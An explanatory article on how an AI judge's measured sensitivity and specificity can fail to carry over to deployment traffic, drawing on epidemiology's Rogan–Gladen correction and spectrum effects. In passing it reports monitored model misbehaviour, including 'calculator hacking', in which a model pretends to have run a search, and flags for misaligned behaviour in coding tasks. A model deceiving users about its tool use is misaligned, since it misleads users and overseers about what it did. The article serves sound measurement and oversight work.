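# Spectrum effects when an AI judge's measured accuracy is applied to deployment traffic

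## Sensitivity, specificity and the correction of a judge's harm count

An AI judge is a language model that labels another model's outputs, for instance as harmful or harmless. Developers use such judges to estimate how often a deployed model does something it should not. Because judges make mistakes, careful developers measure their error rates on items that people have labelled, then use those rates to correct the count. The correction comes from epidemiology, where it is used with imperfect tests for disease. Epidemiologists have long known that a test's error rates tend to differ between groups of patients whose cases are more or less clear-cut. This is a spectrum effect, and because of it a correction that uses error rates from one group can give a wrong answer for another. The same can happen with an AI judge when its accuracy is measured on one collection of items and it is then used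 on a different one.

The main reason to use AI judges is the volume of traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use, and took every label from a GPT-5 grader. Human reviewers could not read that much, and a small random sample is little use for studying something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find about five of the first kind and one of the second.

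### Why the flag rate is not the harm rate

The harm rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the true share of harmful items in a body of traffic. The flag rate is the share that the judge labels harmful, rightly or wrongly. Developers want the harm rate but have the flag rate, which they often report uncorrected. Williams and colleagues report grader outputs, which they describe as "validated but may be imperfect". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra also reports flags. Over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

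When a judge misses harmful items, the flag rate falls below the harm rate, and when it flags harmless ones, the flag rate rises. These errors would cancel only by chance. When harm is rare, false flags usually outnumber misses because there are so many more harmless items to misjudge. OpenAI compares this to medical testing in a footnote, noting that if one person in 10,000 has a disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

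So a correction needs a separate number for each kind of error. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a harmful item, and specificity is the probability that it does not flag a harmless one. "Positive" always means flagged as harmful. Both are estimated from a validation set, a collection of items with trusted human labels that the judge has also labelled. The share of harmful items that it flagged estimates sensitivity, and the share of harmless items that it did not flag estimates specificity.

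The validation set has to include items that the judge did not flag, even though reviewing only the flagged ones takes much less work, especially when harm is rare. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, people checked only the items that several detectors had flagged, and they confirmed 88.4% of the AI judge's flags. That figure is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. It doesn't measure what the judge missed, so the paper does not use it to estimate sensitivity or the harm rate.

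### The correction in two steps

Rogan and Gladen gave the standard adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), whose abstract calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. The derivation is short. Every flag falls either on a harmful item or on a harmless one. Harmful items make up a share of the traffic equal to the harm rate, and the judge flags them with a probability equal to its sensitivity. The rest are harmless, and the judge flags those with probability one minus specificity. Therefore:

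flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

The second step solves this for the harm rate. Collecting the terms that contain it gives harm rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity) on the right-hand side, and so:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The denominator is Youden's J, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula in a more readable form, as (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). The numerator subtracts the flag rate expected if no items were harmful, and the denominator is the difference between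 the rates at which the judge flags harmful and harmless items.

In some papers on AI judges, including Fiedler's, the judge grades answers for correctness and a correct answer counts as positive. Where the subject is harm, their results appear here with harmful as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.

The example used throughout is an invented judge. Its developers validated it on clear-cut cases and found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, so J is 0.93. On real traffic it flags 5.35% of conversations. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.0535 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.93, or about 3.6%. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 5,350. If the correction is right, about 3,420 of those are harmful and 1,930 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 180 harmful conversations.

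The true harm rate is 3.0%, though the judge's operators don't know this. The raw flag rate was nearly 80% too high, and the corrected estimate of 3.6% is still 20% too high. If the judge had made errors on the traffic at the rates seen in validation, 3,000 harmful conversations in 100,000 would have led to 2,850 correct flags and 1,940 false ones, or 4,790 in all. The judge raised 560 more than that. The arithmetic of the correction is right, and the remaining gap can arise even if the developers labelled their validation set with great care.

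A raw flag rate can overstate or understate harm, depending on the true harm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the flag rate overstates harm when the harm rate is below a threshold, and understates it above. The threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. For the invented judge that is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 29%, so its flag rate overstates harm in most deployment traffic, where the harm rate is far lower.

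*Catching One in Five* (2026), by contrast, describes a judge with poor sensitivity, which checked transaction agents in production and caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. With a sensitivity near 0.2, a flag rate of 10% would correspond to a true defect rate between 29% and 56%. The paper gives this range only as an order of magnitude, because its one-in-five figure counts defect patterns, while the formula needs the sensitivity for single turns. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to scale up.

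The first equation also helps with comparisons like the one between Astra and Sol. Under the strong assumption that a judge has the same error rates on both models, half as many flags means that harm fell by half or more, because false flags on harmless items do not fall with the harm.

### What the usual interval covers

A corrected harm rate is an estimate, so a responsible report gives an interval for it. The usual interval accounts for two sources of sampling error. The flag rate in the traffic sample differs slightly by chance from the rate in all the traffic. The measured sensitivity and specificity also contain chance error, because they come from a validation set that is usually much smaller than the traffic sample.

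*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), a primer for epidemiologists, sets out Rogan and Gladen's variance formula. The formula adds three terms, for the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity, and divides the total by J squared, so a weak judge gives a very wide interval. Fiedler measured a J of only 0.094 for one judge grading one model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.094 makes any error in the numerator more than ten times larger.

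The sensitivity term is weighted by the square of the harm rate, and the specificity term by the square of one minus the harm rate. At low harm rates, nearly all the uncertainty from validation therefore comes from specificity. In a worked example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, and correcting for these lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of it comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

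This problem is harder for AI judges because the behaviours of interest can be so rare. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their grader flagged it in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Even if every flag was false, the grader's specificity on that traffic must have been above 0.9996. A specificity of 0.98 would have produced about 2,000 false flags per 100,000 conversations. Ordinary validation sets are too small to measure specificity that precisely. A grader that raised no false flags on a thousand harmless items could still raise about 300 per 100,000.

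Statisticians have improved on the 1978 Rogan–Gladen interval. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several methods on nearly a million simulated data sets. The Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true prevalence much less often than the intended 95% of the time, while a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel and a Bayesian one contained it about as often as they should. Lee and colleagues use the Lang–Reiczigel interval for AI judges. Another option is to resample the data, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. In that study, the judge decided which of 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. Its measured sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. The analysis redrew both the papers under review and the judge's measured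 accuracy 10,000 times.

None of these intervals account for differences between the validation population and the traffic population. They are calculated as if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were fixed numbers, measured with some noise on the validation set, that also apply to the traffic. This is true by construction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), because the human-labelled items and the rest are random parts of a single sample. Few validation sets for harm are built that way. Edwards and colleagues write that the accuracy figures must be "transportable" to the main study, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists the assumption of constant accuracy across all its pairs as a limitation. Lee and colleagues claim that the correction stays unbiased when the two populations differ, but only under a condition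 on how the judge errs.

If the flag rate is lower than the judge's assumed false-positive rate, the corrected harm rate is negative, and if it is higher than the sensitivity, the corrected rate is above 100%. Such impossible results occurred by chance alone in 4% of Flor and colleagues' simulations. They suggest that in real applications these results can mean the accuracy figures do not fit the population, in which case it may be better not to correct until someone has found out why. The invented judge's harm rate of 3.6% looks ordinary, so it would not alert anyone to such a mismatch.

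More validation data does not help with this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) took its accuracy figures from an audit of 288 items, but its target was a different set of 300. It says that a larger audit would narrow the interval but "would not remove the transport assumption". For the invented judge, a larger validation set is arguably worse. Suppose the traffic sample is 100,000 conversations and the validation set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. The 1978 formula then gives a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 4.5%, wide enough to include the true rate of 3.0%. With 10,000 items of each kind and the same measured accuracy, the interval shrinks to between 3.3% and 3.9%, which excludes the true rate.

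## Why a test's error rates change with the mix of cases

The developers of the invented judge validated it carefully, yet the error rates they measured did not hold on real traffic. Medical researchers have known of this problem since the 1970s. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many tests had proved worthless after being introduced with optimism. The two main faults they named were a lack of independence between reading the test and establishing the true diagnosis, and the choice of patients. When a study covers too narrow a range of people with the disease, or of people without it, the measured sensitivity and specificity can be falsely high.

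*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very probably isn't. The test would do worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

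Researchers came to call this spectrum bias, although Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the phrase. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, objected to the name because a test is not biased just for performing differently in different subgroups, since an analysis can report sensitivity and specificity for each one. They proposed "spectrum effect" for the variation itself. Spectrum bias is then the error of applying accuracy measured on one case mix, meaning the shares of easier and harder kinds of item, to another.

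### Sensitivity and specificity as weighted averages

Suppose harmful items come in several kinds, and the judge flags each kind with its own probability. Its overall sensitivity is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how common each kind is among the harmful items. Specificity is the same sort of average over the harmless items:

sensitivity = sum, over the kinds of harmful item, of (share of the harmful items × probability of a flag)

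specificity = sum, over the kinds of harmless item, of (share of the harmless items × probability of no flag)

These identities hold for any test and any way of sorting the cases. The shares add up to one within each group, so sensitivity depends only on what the harmful items are like, and specificity only on what the harmless ones are like. Newman and Kohn (2020) make the same point about disease and "nondisease" in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*.

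One of their examples comes from prenatal screening. If an ultrasound scan at 13 weeks shows no nasal bone, the fetus may have a chromosomal abnormality. The bone was absent in 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome (69%) and in 95 of 295 with other chromosomal abnormalities (32%). As a test for any chromosomal abnormality, the scan has a sensitivity of 52%, which is the average of 69% and 32% weighted by 333 and 295. A hospital where Down syndrome made up a smaller share of the abnormalities would measure a lower sensitivity with the same scan.

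Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) give an example for specificity in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. They rework a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart condition but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76% with these patients in the sample and would have been about 82% without them, which implies that the test wrongly flagged about 60 of the 72. These patients correspond to near-misses, the harmless items that resemble harmful ones.

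The invented judge works the same way. Its items have four levels of severity, and it flags items at each level with a fixed probability. The table compares the case mix of its real traffic with that of a set enriched with near-misses and harmful items.

| Severity level | True status | Probability of a flag | Share of traffic | Share of enriched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: plainly harmless | harmless | 0.02 | 90% | 30% |
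| 2: near-miss | harmless | 0.20 | 7% | 20% |
| 3: mildly harmful | harmful | 0.60 | 2% | 15% |
| 4: plainly harmful | harmful | 0.95 | 1% | 35% |

On the traffic, two-thirds of the harmful items are at level 3, so sensitivity is (2/3 × 0.60) + (1/3 × 0.95), or 0.717. Among the harmless items, 90 out of 97 are at level 1, so specificity is (90/97 × 0.98) + (7/97 × 0.80), or 0.967. In the enriched set, only 30% of the harmful items are at level 3, so sensitivity rises to 0.845, but 40% of the harmless items are near-misses, so specificity drops to 0.908. The same judge misses 28% of the harmful items on the traffic and about 16% in the enriched set, and its false-positive rate nearly triples, from 3.3% on the traffic to 9.2% in the enriched set.

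The developers measured a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 because their clear-cut validation cases came only from levels 1 and 4. Per 100,000 conversations of deployment traffic, the judge makes 2,150 correct flags, 700 fewer than expected from those rates, and 3,200 false flags, 1,260 more than expected. Together, these differences account for the 560 extra flags that were previously unexplained.

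A change in the harm rate does not by itself change either error rate. If harm doubles to 6% of traffic, but there are still two level-3 items for every level-4 item and the harmless items keep their old proportions, sensitivity stays at 0.717 and specificity at 0.967. The error rates change only when whatever changes the harm rate also changes the mix within the harmful or harmless group, as often happens in practice.

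### When the difference changes what a positive result means

Doctors usually want to know how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill. They can work out this post-test probability from a likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

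On its deployment traffic, the invented judge's flags have a likelihood ratio of 21.7, so at a harm rate of 3% about 40% of them are correct. Someone who knew the harm rate but used the figures from clear-cut cases would calculate a ratio of 47.5 and expect 60% of flags to be correct. Using the figures from the enriched set, they would calculate a ratio of 9.2 and expect 22%.

In 2004 Goehring, Perrier and Morabia distinguished spectrum effects from spectrum bias. They held that a spectrum effect leads to spectrum bias when differences in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups also change the likelihood ratios, and so the post-test probabilities. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, adopt this distinction and explain why it might matter. A subgroup with higher sensitivity often has lower specificity, and the two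 changes can partly cancel in the likelihood ratio. Post-test probabilities can also differ without a spectrum effect if the disease is more common in one subgroup.

Elie and Coste applied the scheme to cervical smears from 1,781 women, all of whom also had the reference examination, a colposcopy followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Of the 1,320 women attending routine screening, 5% had lesions. The other 461 had come to referral clinics because of earlier abnormal smears, and 62% of them had lesions. In routine readings, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94% at screening, compared with 93% and 60% at the referral clinics. The likelihood ratio of a positive smear was 12.3 at screening and 2.3 at the referral clinics. For a woman at screening, a positive smear therefore meant about a 41% chance of a lesion. A doctor who used the ratio from the referral clinics would have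 estimated about 12%.

Age was their example of a spectrum effect without spectrum bias. It affected the accuracy of routine readings, but had no significant effect on the likelihood ratios once their model allowed for other factors. The underlying error rates can't follow this pattern exactly. Unless a test is useless, its two likelihood ratios together determine its sensitivity and specificity, so if either error rate differs between two groups, at least one of the ratios must differ too. An effect without a bias is therefore small, or the study lacked the data to detect the bias, or the effect changes the meaning of only one of the two test results.

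The scheme also suits diagnosis better than estimating harm rates. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.45 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 in validation, and both double on the deployment traffic. In both settings, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 22.5, and at a harm rate of 3% about 41% of flags are right. But the judge flags 6.6% of the traffic, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the validation figures estimates the harm rate at 10.7% instead of 3%. For estimating harm rates, spectrum bias therefore has to include any use of error rates from the wrong case mix, even if the likelihood ratio has not changed.

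### Severity as a continuous scale

The four levels are a coarse version of a continuous scale. In 1997 Brenner and Gefeller analysed tests for diseases defined by a threshold on a continuous trait, as diabetes is by blood glucose. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, in which everyone has a true value, X, and anyone whose X is 7 or more has the disease. X can't be observed directly, so the test gives an estimate, Z, which differs from X by some error. Someone far above 7 will almost never test below it, but someone barely above it may do so nearly half the time. Most mistakes therefore happen near the threshold, and the error rates depend on how many people have values close to it.

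In the first scenario, X has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution that shifts up or down while the threshold stays at 7. At a prevalence of 2.3%, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and the sick are the upper tail. About 73% of them are within half a standard deviation of the threshold, compared with under 5% of the healthy. At a prevalence of about 50%, the threshold is at the middle of the distribution, and 38% of each group are that close to it. As the disease becomes more common, the sick are on average further from the threshold and the healthy are closer to it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. In the simulation, both varied by 30% over the range of prevalence, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

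Brenner and Gefeller had found the same pattern. According to Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, they concluded that sensitivity may depend on prevalence about as strongly as the positive predictive value does. (The positive predictive value is the medical name for precision, and textbooks routinely warn that it varies with prevalence.)

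Even in this model, the error rates depend on the shape of the distribution as well as on prevalence. In the second scenario, the distribution of X has two humps, one of mostly healthy people and one of mostly sick people, with few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first scenario. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a study could produce such a distribution by recruiting its cases at a hospital and its controls in the community.

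They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The other tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and 50% using the second's.

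A single scale of severity is a simplification. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that few markers are specific to one disease. For example, a hormone that rises in heart failure also rises in kidney failure, even when the patient is not close to having heart failure. An AI judge could similarly misclassify a harmless conversation because of its vocabulary, or miss a plainly harmful one because it is long or in an unfamiliar language. The weighted average accounts for such errors because it makes no assumption about why some kinds of item are harder. The latent-trait model adds a reason to expect error rates to change with prevalence, and a likely direction for that change.

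### Direct comparisons between groups of patients

The most quoted evidence is about the urine dipstick, a quick test for urinary tract infection. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covered 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before any test result was available, clinicians recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then ran the dipstick and a urine culture, the reference standard. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, who had many typical symptoms, and 0.56 among the other 259, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

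This design suits the purpose because both groups had the same test in the same laboratory, judged against the same standard. The main doubt is about the standard. *Reevaluating the true diagnostic accuracy of dipstick tests* used a statistical method that treats no single test as infallible, and estimated much higher accuracy than the usual comparison with a gold standard does. It put the true sensitivity of one of the dipstick's two components at 98%, whereas an earlier meta-analysis of emergency-department studies had found 56%.

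If a positive culture is false, a dipstick that correctly reads negative is counted as a miss. This would happen more in the low-suspicion group, where fewer patients are infected and a larger share of the positive cultures are likely to be false. But it would take many false cultures to explain the whole gap. If the dipstick's true sensitivity were 0.92 in both groups and it also flagged a fifth of uninfected patients, half of the positive cultures in the low-suspicion group would have to be false. So an imperfect standard probably explains part of the drop, and a real difference between mild and obvious infections is the natural explanation for the rest.

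Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, deliberately created a spectrum effect. Using blood from a random sample of people in the German county of Tirschenreuth, they compared several antibody tests with an assay that measured how well each person's blood neutralised the virus. The assay gave a continuous value, with a cut-off at 20. They first calculated the tests' accuracy for all 856 people in the analysis. Then they recalculated it without the 241 people whose values were between 1 and 100, which left only clear positives and clear negatives. They weighted both results to represent the full cohort of 4,185.

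| Antibody test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear cases only | Specificity, everyone | Specificity, clear cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house ELISA (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

With the same blood and the same kit, the share of truly positive samples that the YHLO test missed fell from about 15% to 4%, while specificity hardly changed. Einhauser and colleagues note that accuracy in the reduced sample closely resembled the manufacturers' figures. Developers had validated the early tests on blood from before the pandemic and from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital. Einhauser and colleagues fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not search for a dramatic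 result.

The study has one real ambiguity. The neutralisation assay, which served as the reference standard, is also most likely to err near its cut-off, so dropping the middle cases removed some of its mistakes along with the hard cases. The effects of these two changes can't be separated using the table.

Kohn and colleagues suspect that something similar happened by accident in studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies with 146 patients in total found 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both recruited patients when it was convenient and may have left out ambiguous scans. A third study took 183 consecutive patients, required a yes or no on every scan, and found 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

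### The correlation with prevalence

Most diagnostic studies do not report how severe their cases were, but nearly all report how many patients had the disease. Researchers have therefore used prevalence as a stand-in for case mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues and Murad and colleagues both describe an analysis of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. The shifts between studies of the same test ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points. Specificity tended to fall by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

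Murad and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took every review of diagnostic accuracy that the Cochrane Collaboration, a publisher of systematic medical reviews, issued between 2003 and early 2020. They excluded meta-analyses with fewer than four studies, as well as case–control studies, in which the investigators decide how many sick and healthy people to include. This left 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses, with a median of 157 patients per study. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into quarters by prevalence, so they were mostly comparing studies of similar tests for the same condition.

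Compared with the lowest quarter of prevalence, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.17 times as high in the second quarter, 1.32 times in the third and 1.47 times in the highest. The odds that it correctly cleared someone without the disease fell to 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times their lowest-quarter level. At these odds ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the highest, so its false-positive rate would double from 5% to about 10%.

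The pattern is persuasive because it progressed steadily across the quarters and held across types of test, condition and setting. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier, smaller analyses may have lacked the power to detect the trend in sensitivity. The gaps were larger when studies were grouped by fixed prevalence cut-offs, with odds ratios of 1.98 for sensitivity and 0.28 for specificity in studies above 75% relative to those at 25% or below.

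The direction matches the latent-trait model's prediction, and the invented judge follows it too. The judge's odds ratios are about 2.2 and 0.34 between its traffic, with 3% harm, and the enriched set, with 50%. Murad and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.38 and 0.65 for studies with a prevalence between 26% and 50%, relative to those at or below 25%. The invented judge is thus affected more by case mix than an average medical test, though the figures from Murad and colleagues are averages over very different tests.

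### Other explanations for the correlation

Murad and colleagues could not show that case mix caused the correlation, which several other mechanisms could also produce. Only 14 of the 92 reviews explicitly discussed spectrum effects as a possible influence on accuracy, and only 7 broke their results down by prevalence.

The most serious rival explanation is an imperfect reference standard, which Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig list among the artefacts of study design in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*. With an imperfect standard, a study underestimates sensitivity less and specificity more as prevalence rises. Measured sensitivity therefore rises and measured specificity falls, which is the pattern Murad and colleagues found. For example, suppose a test has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.95 in every population. Suppose also that the reference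 standard is fairly accurate, correctly classifying 95% of true cases and 98% of non-cases, and that its errors are unrelated to the test's. At a prevalence of 5%, the measured sensitivity would be 0.66 and the measured specificity 0.95. At 50%, they would be 0.88 and 0.91. The reference standard's errors alone produce this difference, which could be mistaken for a large spectrum effect.

Newman and Kohn warn that errors often aren't independent in this way. A mild case may fool both the test and the reference standard, which makes the test look better than it is. When errors are correlated, the direction of the artefact is hard to predict. For AI judges, the reference standard is a human label, and people also make mistakes on borderline items.

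A shift in the threshold for calling a result positive would produce the same pattern, since a lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Leeflang and colleagues mention that readers may be influenced by how much disease they expect. The smear study offers some evidence of this, because two pathologists also read the slides without knowing the setting or the patient's history. They read independently and settled disagreements by consensus. Compared with the routine readings, the gap between screening and referral clinics shrank from 34 points to 15 in specificity and from 23 points to 14 in sensitivity. Expectation may therefore explain about half of the original difference, although the consensus procedure could also have narrowed the gaps. An AI judge that labels each conversation separately under a fixed prompt gets no information about the harm rate in the surrounding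 traffic, so expectation should shift its threshold less.

Referral is better understood as one way the case mix changes than as a rival explanation, though it is sometimes listed as one. A specialist clinic receives patients whom someone already suspects of having the disease. Those who have it tend to be sicker than patients elsewhere, and those who don't have it had something that looked like it. Referral therefore raises prevalence. It also raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, because each is an average weighted by the mix of cases.

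Murad and colleagues also mention an argument, citing Li and Fine, that the correlation concerns only the accuracy measured in samples, and that in theory a test's sensitivity and specificity in the population remain independent of prevalence. This is right as a matter of definition. For the invented judge, doubling the harm rate without changing the case mix changes neither its sensitivity nor its specificity. But this helps little when someone has to use a published figure, because every sample has a case mix, and so does every population in which people will use the test.

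The correlation therefore supports treating a difference in prevalence as a warning. Murad and colleagues advise clinicians to compare the prevalence in a published study with their own, because a very different figure may indicate a different spectrum of disease. The difference does not show whether a particular test's accuracy will rise or fall. Newman and Kohn give the example of prostate cancer, where widespread blood screening raises the apparent prevalence by finding many small tumours. A doctor's physical examination would miss most of these, so its sensitivity would fall as prevalence rose.

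Changing the definition of the disease can also break the usual pattern. Newman and Kohn describe a study of blocked leg arteries in which the investigators tried several definitions, from at least 50% blockage to at least 70%. The strictest definition made the disease rarer, yet sensitivity rose from 73% to 86% because the remaining cases were more severe. Specificity fell from 83% to 76% because patients with fairly serious blockages now counted as healthy.

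A test's accuracy can also differ between groups with similar prevalence. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in 106 patients with indigestion in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. The reference standard, a genetic test (PCR), found the infection in 98.1% of the Portuguese patients and 93.1% of the Mozambicans. To evaluate microscopy as a test, the same experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from both countries. They detected 100 of 104 infections in Portugal, a sensitivity of 96.2%, and 63 of 95 in Mozambique, or 66.3%.

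Lunet and colleagues think the likely reason is that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among infections that both methods detected, bacterial density was mild in 20.6% of the Mozambican cases and 5.0% of the Portuguese ones. They could not test this explanation directly because they could not grade density in the infections that the microscope missed. The laboratories also prepared the PCR samples differently in the two countries, but if PCR missed some low-density infections in Mozambique, the microscope's true sensitivity there would have been even lower.

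In Mozambique, 63.7% of patients tested positive by microscopy. Correcting that figure with the test's sensitivity in Portugal, and assuming no false positives, would give an infection rate of about 66%, far below the 93.1% measured by PCR.

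## What must stay the same for a correction to carry over

The corrected infection rate for Mozambique was 27 points too low because it relied on a sensitivity measured in Portugal. The target traffic has no trusted labels, so any correction of this kind has to use a quantity measured on the validation set, and the result is right only if that quantity is the same in the target traffic. Developers can assume either that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets or that a flag is equally likely to be right in both.

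*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) divides estimation with a ready-made classifier into two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers label a sample from a base dataset and estimate how often each classifier output occurs with each true label. In the extrapolation phase, they run the classifier on a new, unlabeled dataset and assume that part of this relationship has not changed.

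The results for a judge that either flags an item or doesn't fit in a table with four cells: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, harmless and passed. The harm rate, sensitivity and specificity together determine the whole table, as do the flag rate and the shares of flagged and unflagged items that are harmful. The assumption of stable error rates is that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the traffic as in the validation set. The assumption of a stable calibration curve is that items with the same judge output are harmful equally often in both. This curve shows the share of items that are harmful at each score, or at just two points, flagged and unflagged, for a yes-or-no judge.

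Assuming stable error rates leads to the Rogan–Gladen correction, while assuming a stable calibration curve leads to a simpler sum. Suppose half the items in the invented judge's clear-cut validation set are harmful. Then 97.9% of the flagged items there are harmful, and so are 4.9% of the unflagged ones. On the traffic, where the judge flags 5.35%, the estimated harm rate is 0.0535 × 0.979 + 0.9465 × 0.049, or about 9.8%, more than three times the true 3.0%. As Wu and Resnick point out, estimates made this way can't leave the range of the curve, so the estimate for any traffic would be at least 4.9%, even if none of it were harmful. Assuming stable error rates has the opposite weakness of exaggerating changes, and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%.

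If the harm rate differs between the validation set and the traffic, the judge's error rates and its predictive values can't both stay the same unless the judge is perfect. Fixed error rates give a flag a fixed likelihood ratio, so the probability that a flagged item is harmful changes with the harm rate.

Developers can guarantee one of the assumptions by how they choose items for labelling. Sampling by judge output preserves the calibration curve but distorts the error rates, while random sampling within each true label does the reverse. Suppose developers draw 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations at random from the invented judge's traffic. About 402 of the flagged ones and 9 of the unflagged ones would be harmful. These shares are right for the traffic, so weighting them by the flag rate recovers the true harmful share of 3.0%. But computing error rates directly from the 2,000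 items would give a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 62%, when the true figures are 72% and 97%. Wu and Resnick warn against this mistake.

### Whether the label produces the text or the text produces the label

A validation set collected elsewhere comes with no such guarantee, so the choice of assumption has to rest on an argument about how the data arise. Wu and Resnick give a causal explanation for each assumption. In "intrinsic" data generation, the label produces the features, which are whatever the classifier can see. For example, a disease causes symptoms, and a buyer who already wants to recommend a product writes a review that says so. In "extrinsic" data generation, the features produce the label. For example, readers decide whether a review is helpful after seeing how long and polite it is.

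The intrinsic story does lead to stable error rates. Sensitivity is a weighted average over kinds of item, and each possible text can be treated as its own kind. The judge sees only the text, so it flags a given text with the same probability in every dataset. If harmfulness also produces the same texts in the same proportions everywhere, the weights don't change, and neither does sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to specificity.

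One might expect a mirror-image argument to lead from the extrinsic story to a stable calibration curve. Wu and Resnick show that it fails. The share of flags that are right is also an average over texts:

share of flags that are right = sum, over texts, of (probability that the text is harmful × share of flagged items with that text)

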